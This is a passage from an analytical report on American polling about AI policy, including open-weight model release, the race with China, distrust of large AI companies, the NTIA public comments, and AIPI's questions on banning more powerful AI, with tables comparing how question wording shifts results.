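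The May 2024 version comes closest to the dilemma of open release, because a published model reaches everyone, including bad actors. But a supporter of openness could still sincerely choose "keeping dangerous models out of the hands of bad actors" if she thought that most models are not dangerous and that companies should publish those.

### Caution against the race with China

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that they would let China take the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, lists Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and former White House adviser David Sacks among those who have made this argument. Pollsters have asked the public about it in many ways.

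Some of the evidence comes from AIPI, including the June 2024 poll in TIME. The rest comes from organisations that don't campaign for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters that a Democratic and a Republican firm conducted together in December 2025. The firms drew names at random from a national voter file, not from an opt-in panel. Swartz's figures come from a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A month earlier, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters online about a similar trade-off. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September. The table paraphrases the choices.

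| Poll | Cautious choice | Competitive choice | Result | Share of the decided for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI in TIME, June 2024 | A careful approach that prevents the release of tools terrorists and adversaries could use | Move as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% for caution in each party | Not published |
| Same poll | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and tests | Build as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% | 68% |
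| AIPI in Robertson, July 2024 | Keep Americans safe from AI | Keep America ahead of China | Caution by 15 points | About 59% |
| Fox News in Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 | About 80% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33% | 57% |
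| Change Research in Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Keep the lead | Majority for caution | Not published |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Review advanced models for serious risks before release | Add no review requirements and help companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% | 78% |
| Politico in Goddard, September 2026 | Slow down and potentially fall behind | Don't accept that cost | Split | About half |

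Support for caution never trails in these polls, but its lead ranges from about four to one down to nothing. Much of that variation seems to depend on whether the question mentions a drawback to caution. The Fox question, as Balara describes it, stated a benefit of racing ahead but no drawback to being careful, so a voter could reasonably hope for both caution and the lead. The Politico question, as Goddard describes it, ruled out having both by asking whether falling behind was acceptable. Respondents were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

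AIPI's largest margins have another cause, which is that the cautious options mention terrorists, bioweapons or nuclear attacks, while the competitive options offer speed. Caution led by much less in the July 2024 question, which according to Robertson simply set safety against competition. The Napolitan result, from a sponsor with no known stake in AI caution, is close to the July 2024 result.

Change Research's poll fits this pattern less well. Its question mentioned that America might lose its lead, and a majority still chose stricter rules. Swartz's article gives no percentages, though, so the size of that majority is unclear. In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, from March 2025, majorities in every party supported stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. Most of those voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

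Support for working with other countries depends just as much on the alternative offered. In June 2026, AIPI asked about shared international safety standards, compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and included the objection that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 55% to 26%. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) had asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently, and respondents split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. Acting independently is a more attractive option than merely opposing a treaty, and the Fox question did not compare AI regulation to air safety.

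### How much Americans want to lead

Other pollsters have asked how much leadership in AI matters without asking what people would give up for it. These results are easy to misread because the headline percentage depends on which answers the pollster counts as calling leadership important.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too or not at all important. It would be accurate to say either that fewer than half of Americans care strongly about leading or that 77% care at least somewhat.

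Much of the apparent disagreement with other polls disappears once the cut-off is the same. Gallup found that 79% considered it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, close to Pew's 77%. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed in spring 2025 rated American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. RAND treated the result as "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win, but only 37% gave the top score, and a 6 is a lukewarm answer to whether the country must win. Similarly, Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* (2025) reports that 60% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about losing, but barely half of that group were very or extremely concerned.

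The most useful comparison comes from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), in which 2,140 adults from a probability panel, interviewed in late September, rated on the same scale how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About half gave promoting innovation that rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with countries like China. The figure for competition is close to Pew's 43%, which also comes from a probability panel.

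AP-NORC's results show that far more Americans feel strongly about control than about competition, but not what they would sacrifice, because respondents could rate everything highly. Overall, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say too fast (54% against 76%) and gave competition more weight. Pew found the same partisan divide over leadership, which 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered extremely or very important. Age made a bigger difference, with 56% of people over 65 and 26% of those under 30 rating leadership that highly.

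In Pew's survey, 36% of respondents thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. By the measure described earlier, though, the best Chinese open model was three months behind the best closed models even in December. So when a pollster warns that America may lose its lead under strict rules, a third of the public may think it already has.

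### Competing with Chinese open models

People who make the most common strategic case for open release accept that America is ahead but worry about who will use its models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that most Chinese labs attract users around the world by publishing their models and charging little for their services. Those users improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concludes that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will lose the global ecosystem to China. The industry letter that Microsoft published in August also said that American leadership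 would be judged "not by one frontier AI model" but by how widely an open ecosystem spread.

The American and Chinese governments have both accepted part of this argument. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, note that both governments' action plans call for open models, and describe this as a shift for the United States. Trump voters who were unmoved by Vance's argument in 2024 might think differently now that a Trump administration has endorsed openness, but no pollster has asked them again.

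The polls on racing China are little help in judging this argument because they measure how fast people want America to build AI, while publishing a model mainly changes who can use it once it exists. Ruth, the voter who wants models tested and then published, could choose the careful option in the Fox poll and still hope that American open models beat Qwen in Brazil and India. A hawk could choose the rapid option and want the weights kept secret so that Chinese labs learn nothing from them. A campaigner would therefore be wrong to count Ruth as an opponent of open release and the hawk as a supporter.

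People who want America to lead might also favour either publishing models, so that the world builds on American technology, or keeping them secret, so that China can't copy them. AIPI came closest to separating these views in January 2025, when it asked how the country should keep its lead over China. Export controls and security requirements to hold China back got 45%, subsidies and lighter regulation to speed America up got 25%, and 30% weren't sure. Among those who chose, 64% preferred holding China back, which suggests that a policy giving Chinese labs free copies of American models might be unpopular. But open release was not one of the options, and AIPI did not mention the foreign customers American companies might lose to Chinese rivals.

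The polls give supporters of openness reason to doubt that "we must beat China" will persuade the public on its own. When pollsters set competition against safety, competition at best tied. An argument like Hedlin's, that safer American open models would leave the world less dependent on riskier ones, might do better because it doesn't ask voters to give up safety. It might also fail once an opponent pointed out that China's army could download the models too.

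The effect of withholding a model depends on which models people can already download. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. An American company that keeps a model private denies China something only if the model is better than the best Chinese open one. Publishing a model that is well ahead gives away a lead of several months. None of these polls told respondents how large the gap was, or that people could still download the Chinese models if America banned open release.

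The pollsters also did not ask whether Americans mind using Chinese models themselves. In RAND's survey, 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, yet RAND also noted that DeepSeek's chatbot had topped both American app stores a few months before. Someone worried about Chinese surveillance might reject the app, which sends questions to the company's servers, but accept an open model running on her own computer. Questions about "the race with China" cannot measure that difference.

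## Distrust of large AI companies and the case for openness

Supporters of open release argue that a few companies should not control AI, which is a more popular argument than competition with China. In September 2023, three-quarters of Americans chose a statement to that effect over its opposite. But in the same month, AIPI's respondents opposed open-sourcing powerful models by 47% to 23%. Many people who distrust the companies therefore do not want the models published.

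### How far the distrust goes

The 75% comes from a survey of 1,006 adults that the polling firm SSRS conducted from September 8 to 11, 2023. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, sponsored the survey and published the wording in *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023). SSRS first told respondents that Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft "dominate artificial intelligence", then asked them to choose between two views. Three-quarters chose the view that these firms had too much power and that someone should stop them "controlling all aspects of AI". The other quarter said it was "okay" for the companies to dominate because they "can provide more effective and efficient services".

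The majority view was easy to choose because the question presented the companies' dominance as a fact, had no "not sure" option, and was about control of "all aspects of AI", which few people would want any company to have. Only half the sample answered it, so the margin of error is about 4 points. Vanderbilt's report skips from question 2 to question 4, which suggests that the other half answered a different version whose result Vanderbilt left out.

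Other pollsters have since found similar distrust. In the July 2026 YouGov poll that Axios reported, 71% said big tech companies had too much power and 2% said too little. The Little Tech Association, which paid for the poll, represents smaller rivals of those companies, but no plausible slant in the wording would reverse so large a gap. A year earlier, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 59% of registered voters thought AI gave more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that voters had come to fear big technology companies more than big government.

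Anthropic, itself one of the large AI companies, commissioned the largest survey. YouGov interviewed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to Anthropic (2026). The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 points, but a large opt-in sample can be as unrepresentative as a small one. The other 85% includes people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so not all of them distrusted the companies.

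Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry. It had more to gain from another finding, that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, because it was proposing mandatory independent safety tests and government power to block dangerous models. It also sells closed models, and its published results don't cover open release.

The level of trust that surveys find depends heavily on the question. Fathom (2025), a report from an organisation that promotes new ways of governing AI, put trust in tech companies at 50%, compared with 35% for the federal government and 56% for independent experts. All three figures are higher than Anthropic's, so Fathom's question was probably easier to say yes to. But the companies' figure is 35 points higher, enough to move them ahead of the government. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee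 AI, the tech industry came first with 28%, though state governments, Congress and the president together drew 61%.

Respondents favored independent experts over AI companies in both Anthropic's survey and Fathom's. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports the same result from Fathom's March 2026 poll of 2,036 people. There is much weaker evidence that Americans trust AI companies less than they trust the government.

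### From distrust to open release

Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, make the case for openness at New America, an American think tank. In their account, the early internet left plenty of room for newcomers until a few large companies came to dominate it, and many of those companies now lead in AI. They warn that if policymakers dwell on the risks of open models, most AI innovation will stay in the same hands. To get from this worry to the open release of powerful models, a person has to accept five claims:

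1. A few companies control powerful AI.
2. They should not have that much control.
3. Publishing the weights of powerful models would take much of it away.
4. No other remedy would work as well.
5. The gain would be worth the added danger of misuse.

Most Americans accept that the companies have too much control. It is less clear whether publishing weights would reduce that control. People who download a model no longer depend on its developer, but they still need hardware to run it, and Vanderbilt told respondents in another question that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had "captured the market for processing power". A small firm that replaces OpenAI's service with a free model may end up renting Amazon's data centres to run it.

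The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, also expected a limited effect. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) predicts that open weights may spread power among businesses that build products on AI models. The agency is more doubtful about competition among the developers of the most advanced models, because training them takes vast resources. It also warns that everybody could come to depend on one very popular open model.

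NTIA lists Meta, which owns Facebook, along with Google and Microsoft among the developers that had published model weights, so three of the four companies that Vanderbilt's respondents wanted to rein in had published open models themselves. A company loses control of each model it publishes, whatever its motives, and supporters of openness can cite this in reply. But the company still decides which models to publish and when to stop, and NTIA notes that these developers did not always publish their most advanced ones.

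Many people who do not trust the large AI companies do not trust the alternatives either. In the Little Tech poll, fewer than one in five respondents trusted big tech companies to manage the development and deployment of AI, and nearly half trusted none of the listed institutions, which included small businesses. Open release would give a powerful model to small businesses, foreign governments and strangers, so a voter who trusts nobody has as much reason to fear it as to welcome it.

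Openness might be more attractive if supporters linked it to independent experts, the group people trust most. Outside experts can study a published model without the developer's permission. But a developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers, an arrangement NTIA describes, so people who mainly want independent inspection could get it without open release.

AIPI's question came closest to testing the whole argument. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, reproduces the full question from September 2023, and it is almost identical to the one AIPI asked in May 2024. In both polls, respondents read that openness would keep the power of AI from being "concentrated in the hands of a few entities". They then read about biological weapons, and most of those who took a side said no. (The match also rules out new arguments as the reason why opposition was higher in 2024, although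 the samples still differed.)

Vanderbilt described the sharing of power very differently. In its question on breaking up the big AI companies, it told respondents that supporters "feel it would be safer if no company dominated all parts of AI". The only argument it gave for the companies was that they could provide better services if they had more control. Respondents favoured a breakup by 68% to 32%. Americans may like the idea of spreading power over AI when it sounds safe and dislike it when it sounds like arming terrorists. If so, their view of open release would depend on which description they believed.

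### Other remedies for concentrated power

Trivedi and Meysenburg name government regulation and AI run by public bodies as two other ways to make AI serve the public. Pollsters have asked about both, and about antitrust law.

| Proposal | Poll | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate big tech companies as public utilities | Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September 2023 | 76% | 24% |
| Create a publicly run AI hub to compete with the big companies | Same | 73% | 27% |
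| Break up the big AI companies | Same | 68% | 32% |
| Have a federal agency regulate the use of AI | Same | 62% | 38% |
| Use existing antitrust laws against tech companies | Little Tech Association in Axios, July 2026 | 68% | 3% |

Vanderbilt's percentages would probably have been lower on both sides if respondents could have answered "not sure." None of its questions was about open release, and a company could comply with any of these proposals without publishing a model. Under the public-utility rule, for example, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to give small businesses equal access to their services at uniform prices, but could keep their model weights private.

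Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% supported a much stronger measure, forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. This would give the public a share in the companies, again without publishing anything. Some supporters, though, may have been more interested in the money than in who controls AI.

By a rough calculation, at most 31% of the people who wanted to curb big tech's power could have supported open release. This assumes that the 23% who said yes to open-sourcing in AIPI's September 2023 poll all belonged to the 75% who wanted to curb that power in Vanderbilt's poll. Leaving out AIPI's undecided respondents raises the limit to 44%. These figures are approximate because AIPI polled voters and Vanderbilt polled all adults, but distrust of the companies clearly did not lead most of the people who felt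 it to support openness.

Distrust of large AI companies does not necessarily lead to support for open-sourcing, and Republicans show this most clearly. In Vanderbilt's survey, 76% of Republicans wanted to limit big tech's power over AI, the same share as among Democrats, and 67% wanted to break up the big AI companies. The following May, 5% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats said yes to open-sourcing powerful models. The parties also disagreed about relying on the government. When Vanderbilt asked whether federal agencies should have their own AI experts or use private contractors because the government is already too big, 56% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats chose contractors.

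People can want regulation without trusting the regulator much. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, so at least 51% wanted government involvement without that trust. People can also want regulation without distrusting AI companies. Those who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted the companies more than the public did, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved.

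Digital Currency Group, a cryptocurrency company, has promoted a survey that links concentrated power more directly to a technical remedy. Inside Telecom's *Americans Support Decentralized AI for More Control, Trust* reports that three-quarters of Americans agreed that AI would benefit more people if a few major players did not control it. The article's remedy, however, is "decentralized AI", meaning networks that run on a blockchain, not published model weights. The survey statement also mentioned no drawbacks or risks, and people readily agree with appealing statements that leave these out.

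### The public comments on open weights

The main evidence of support for openness comes from a government consultation. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to seek views on AI models with widely available weights. NTIA, part of that department, accepted written comments until March 27, 2024, and received 332.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, had submitted one of the 332 comments himself. He gave all of them, more than half a million words, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in a single prompt and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in instalments. Both models estimated that roughly 80% of the comments were broadly in favour of open-source AI. Ball didn't have time to check this by hand, but his own impression was closer to 70%, and he suggested that ambiguous comments might explain the difference.

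Ball's post doesn't define "broadly in favor" or show how the models classified each comment. A language model asked for a percentage based on half a million words may estimate it without counting. Aaronson, who examined the consultation for a Canadian think tank, also found that most comments supported open-source systems. This confirms that supporters were the larger side, but not whether they made up 70% or 80%.

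Many supporters of openness had no models to sell, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress, which Ball says saw benefits for civil rights and transparency. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions on open rivals, though they might have gained from them. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety, was among the minority on the other side. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommends preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

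In July 2024, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It thought the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that officials monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some kinds of models later. It also wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are published.

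This outcome doesn't show that the number of supportive comments decided the policy. NTIA wrote that its findings rested "in large part" on the comments and its meetings with experts and other interested groups. But Aaronson found that NTIA's report included no details about the public response, and the agency cancelled a discussion where she had hoped to ask why. An agency may reasonably give more weight to one comment with good evidence about biological weapons than to fifty that only state a preference.

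### Why the comments and the polls can both be accurate

After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326 comments: 241 from individuals, 30 from firms, 25 from think tanks and research groups, 17 from non-profits, 9 from trade associations and 4 from others. The individuals amount to about one in a million American adults. NTIA had done little to publicise the consultation, and most commenters skipped most of its 52 questions. Those who wrote generally had a direct stake in the subject, for example as computer scientists, engineers or artists, and very few were ordinary consumers.

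A consultation like this shows what people with strong views think, what specialists know, and which interests have organised. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* lists many of the organisations that commented, including Meta, IBM and the investment firm a16z. Databricks, a data company, wanted developers to be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level", meaning for the most advanced models. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and later helped found the Little Tech Association, also praised open models.

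Firms that build on open models have good reason to write in because they know a ban would cost them money, while the people a misused model might harm don't know in advance that they will be affected. Aaronson cites the economist Mancur Olson's point that citizens spend their limited time on the few issues they care about most. For most Americans in early 2024, model weights were not one of those issues.

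A population survey, by contrast, is meant to count everyone equally, so an engineer who has worked with open models for years has the same influence on the result as someone who has just heard the term. The survey can therefore estimate how many people hold a view, but not how well they understand the subject or whether they would act on it.

The comments and the polling are consistent if supporters of openness were much more likely than opponents to comment. Suppose the public had 23 supporters for every 47 opponents, as in AIPI's September 2023 poll, and each comment came from a different person. If the comments divided 80 to 20 in favor of openness, supporters were (80/20) × (47/23), or about eight times, as likely as opponents to comment. If they divided 70 to 30, as Ball thought, supporters were about five times as likely. A difference of that size is entirely possible when only one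 adult in a million comments.

The two groups could also have overlapped, since a supporter in Ball's tally who wanted the most advanced models closed at first could have answered "no" to AIPI's question.

Ball concluded that openness should be the default and that those who want restrictions must prove their case, because a "broad range of societal actors" had made their position clear. That description fits the specialists and organised groups that commented, but their comments don't show what the public wanted, and the polls don't show that the commenters were wrong. If the commenters favoured openness because they understood the technology, other Americans might come to agree as they learned more, but better information might change few minds if the commenters mainly stood to benefit.

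Researchers could find out what an informed public thinks of open release by giving a random sample of people balanced information and time to discuss it. Aaronson describes a similar project from 2022, in which Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries for a weekend to consider policies on online bullying and harassment. A control group of comparable size answered the same questionnaires but did not join the discussions, so the organisers could measure the discussions' effect. No known study has used this method for open release.

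## Polls on waiting until AI is proven safe

AIPI stopped asking directly about open-sourcing after 2024 but kept asking whether companies should have to wait for proof of safety before building more powerful AI. In January 2025 and June 2026, it asked Americans to choose between pairs of options drawn from a temporary ban on building more powerful AI until it is proven safe, a set of safety mandates, and no regulation. None of the options mentioned publishing a model. The ban easily beat no regulation, but only a fifth of respondents chose it over the mandates, so the same poll could be used to claim either that most Americans want to wait for proof or that few do.

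### Three options, two at a time

From January 19 to 21, 2025, AIPI asked 1,228 people from web panels about the choices, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. On June 10 and 11, 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters about reworded versions of the choices, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 | Share of the decided for the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48% to 18%, 34% not sure | 63% to 17%, 19% not sure | 73%, then 79% |
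| Mandates or ban | 58% to 20%, 22% not sure | 66% to 21%, 13% not sure | 74%, then 76% |
| Mandates or no regulation | 73% to 7%, 20% not sure | 78% to 8%, 14% not sure | 91% both times |

Most of the ban's 15-point gain against no regulation comes from a fall in "not sure" answers. In January 2025, 66% of respondents picked a side, and 73% of those picked the ban. If that split had stayed the same while the share picking a side grew to 80%, support for the ban would have reached 0.727 × 80, or 58%. So about 10 of the 15 points reflect fewer undecided answers, and about 5 reflect a shift towards the ban among those who picked a side. By the same method, fewer undecided answers account for about 7 of the 8 points that mandates gained against the ban and all 5 that they gained against no regulation.

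Among people who took a side, support for the ban over no regulation rose from 73% to 79%, the only noticeable change. The margin of error on that rise is about 5.4 points, so the true increase could easily be much smaller.

One reason for the fall in "not sure" answers is the switch from a general sample to likely voters. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 33% of those who had not voted in 2024 or had backed a minor candidate were unsure whether to choose the ban or no regulation, compared with about 18% of those who had voted for Trump or Harris. If a third of a general sample answered like the first group, 23% of the whole sample would be unsure, which is 4 points above June's 19% but far below the 34% of January 2025. AIPI also began giving less weight to people who failed attention checks, and the public had another 17 months to hear about AI, but the polls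 don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

### How AIPI changed the options

AIPI rewrote all three options between the surveys, and the mandates changed most.

| Option | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Building systems "larger" than today's is illegal "for the time being"; companies may build more powerful ones only after research proves them safe | The same, with "more powerful" in place of "larger" |
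| Mandates | "Safety mandates": companies must adopt safety measures and security standards, and may release a model only once a government board certifies that they have dealt with extreme risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks | "Regulatory guardrails": companies must adopt the same measures and standards, and their models must include guardrails against extreme risks such as bioweapons and "evading human control" |
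| No regulation | Rules apply only to users, who answer for illegal use; producers face no additional regulation | Users bear all responsibility for illegal activity; producers face no additional regulation |

The 2025 mandate required a model to have official approval, in the form of a certificate from the board, before it could go on the market. The 58% and 73% who chose mandates that year therefore chose a safety condition on release. In 2026 AIPI removed the board. Companies would have to build in guardrails, but nobody would have to inspect them before release, so the 66% and 78% who chose mandates that year were not choosing such a condition.

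Among respondents who took a side, support for the mandates was about the same with certification as without it. Perhaps respondents cared little about who checks a model, or paid more attention to the word "safety" and the mention of bioweapons than to the procedure. The samples also differed, which may have hidden a real difference in support.

For these three choices, respondents read what each policy would do but no argument against any of them, although *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes the June survey as mostly forced choices that paired each option "against its strongest objection". The guardrails would keep AI from helping to make bioweapons, and AIPI mentioned no cost in money, delay or lost ground to China, and no benefit of leaving companies unregulated. Given that wording, 91% support among decided respondents is unsurprising. Support was lower, between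 59% and 71%, on the June questions about pre-release testing that included critics' arguments.

The 2025 Axios Harris poll, which AIPI did not run, did mention a downside to waiting. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted faster breakthroughs, even if that meant mistakes. So a large majority can still favor caution when a question mentions delay. But many people would accept a later breakthrough more readily than a lost job or a Chinese lead, and "get it right the first time" is hard to disagree with.

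### A ban on building leaves existing models free

AIPI's ban would apply to training a model, not to publishing it. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, could not train it if it would be more powerful than any existing system, even with no plan to release it. But if Heron already existed when the ban began, the ban would not stop the developer from publishing its weights.

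The ban could even help open models catch up with the best closed ones, which they trail by a few months. Under AIPI's wording, developers could not go beyond the most powerful existing system, but those behind could keep building until they matched it, and then publish their models. Within a year, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as the best closed one was when the ban began. Someone who mainly fears criminals getting powerful AI could reasonably consider that a poor result.

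The 2025 mandate was closer to open release because it controlled "release", which covers both selling access and publishing weights. Once the board had certified Heron, the developer could have done either. This option fully matched the view of Ruth, the voter who wants models tested and then published, but none was available for her neighbour, who distrusts government testing and wants the weights kept private.

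The effect of the 2026 guardrails on open release depends on how officials would interpret them, which respondents had no way to know. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so a strict official might conclude that an open-weight model can never meet the requirement. That would amount to a ban on open release for the most advanced models. A more lenient official might accept any model that had guardrails when it was published.

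AIPI also didn't say who would do the research that would end the ban, or what would count as proof. Developers can test a powerful model but can't currently prove it safe, so a ban that sounds temporary could last for many years. Some of the 63% may have had a pause of a few months in mind.

### How the alternative changes the answer

AIPI's June 2026 questions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, show how much support for a policy depends on what respondents can choose instead. The option of a local ban had identical wording in two questions: new data centres would not be allowed in the respondent's community. When the alternative was a data centre with no rules on its AI systems, 57% chose the ban and 21% the data centre. When those systems would be subject to guardrails, only 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centre. Among the decided, support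 for the ban fell from 73% to 45%. (A third question paired the two kinds of data centre, and the regulated one won by 73% to 6%.)

Support for the ban fell by 19 points among Democrats, 18 among independents and 20 among Republicans. The similar drops suggest that the change came from the question rather than from respondents' politics. A two-way choice measures only which option people prefer, so a policy can gain or lose a majority even if nobody's opinion of it changes.

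The reason the answers changed is less clear. The proposed guardrails for AI were safety requirements, transparency rules and job protections such as retraining. They would not reduce noise, water use or electricity bills, so residents who opposed data centres for those reasons should have given the same answer both times, unless the promise of retraining persuaded them. Some respondents may have preferred whichever option looked like a compromise.

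The crosstabs show the full sample for both questions, so at least 19% of voters chose the ban in one question but not the other. If they saw the questions one after the other, the contrast may have encouraged some to switch answers. AIPI could have avoided this by showing each version to a different half of the sample.

Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell even more, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was guardrails. At least 42% of voters, or two-thirds of the ban's supporters, therefore stopped choosing it once guardrails were an option. The AI Policy Institute interpreted the 63% as mainly a rejection of no regulation rather than a demand for prohibition, and the drop supports that reading.

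They also show that most people in the middle don't want a ban, but would much rather have one than no regulation if they can't have guardrails. 21% of voters preferred the ban to guardrails and 8% preferred no regulation to guardrails, which leaves 71% who either preferred guardrails or were unsure about one of the choices. If the 21% still chose the ban and the 8% still chose no regulation when AIPI offered only those two options, the middle group accounted for 63 − 21 = 42 points of the ban's support and 17 − 8 = 9 points of the support for no regulation, a ratio of nearly five to one. The same calculation for January 2025 gives 28 points to 11, or about two and a half to one.

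Whether support for the ban differed by education depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of people with a college degree supported the ban, as did 63% of people without one. When the alternative was guardrails, support was 13% among graduates and 25% among everyone else.

### Democrats moved towards the ban

In January 2025 the parties agreed almost exactly about the ban. By June 2026 they were well apart.

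| Ban or no regulation | January 2025 | June 2026 | Share of the decided for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 47% to 20% | 73% to 11% | 70%, then 87% |
| Independents | 48% to 16% | 60% to 17% | 75%, then 78% |
| Republicans | 48% to 18% | 56% to 24% | 73%, then 70% |

Democrats accounted for nearly all of the modest rise among decided respondents. Their 17-point increase is well beyond its margin of error, roughly 9 points if Democrats made up about a third of the January sample. The 3-point changes among independents and Republicans could easily be due to chance.

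The choice between the ban and mandates shows a similar pattern. In January 2025, 16% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans preferred the ban. By June 2026, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans did. Each party's shift is only about as large as its margin of error, but together the shifts reverse which party was more likely to prefer the ban.

The AI Policy Institute's topline results show a 17-point partisan gap on the question about a ban or no regulation, and gaps of 14 and 15 points on banning data centres, although the institute called partisan differences "negligible" and said the widest gap in the survey was 11 points, on export controls. Differences were small on most of the safety questions it highlighted, but often not when a ban was one of the options.

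Polling from outside AIPI also found that the parties had switched positions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Still, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. President Trump may partly explain the switch. He has resisted calls to slow AI down, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. By 2026, many Democrats may have seen "no regulation" as his policy, although no pollster has tested this.

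### Superhuman AI: never, later or now

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, published a survey with a wider range of answers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm reached people by text message and through an online panel. It says they were all randomly selected but does not explain how the panel recruited its members.

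The survey described two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" would work independently and match skilled professionals at tasks such as research, medicine and law. "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best people at nearly everything and could improve itself. Bryson Gillette then sorted respondents by how they thought companies should develop each kind.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
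| Never develop it, or only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 56% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Sixty-four percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI now, but not all of them wanted to wait for proof that it is safe. About 34% of all respondents would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe, while 30% said that nobody should ever develop it. A law that lifted a ban after such proof would therefore satisfy only the 34%.

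The 64% is three times the 21% who chose a ban over guardrails in AIPI's poll. Part of the gap is because the polls described different technology. AIPI asked about anything more powerful than today's systems, even if only slightly, while Bryson Gillette described machines that could "outmaneuver human organizations". The alternatives also differed. Voters in AIPI's poll could choose guardrails meant to keep AI under human control, so they could get much of the safety they wanted without a ban.

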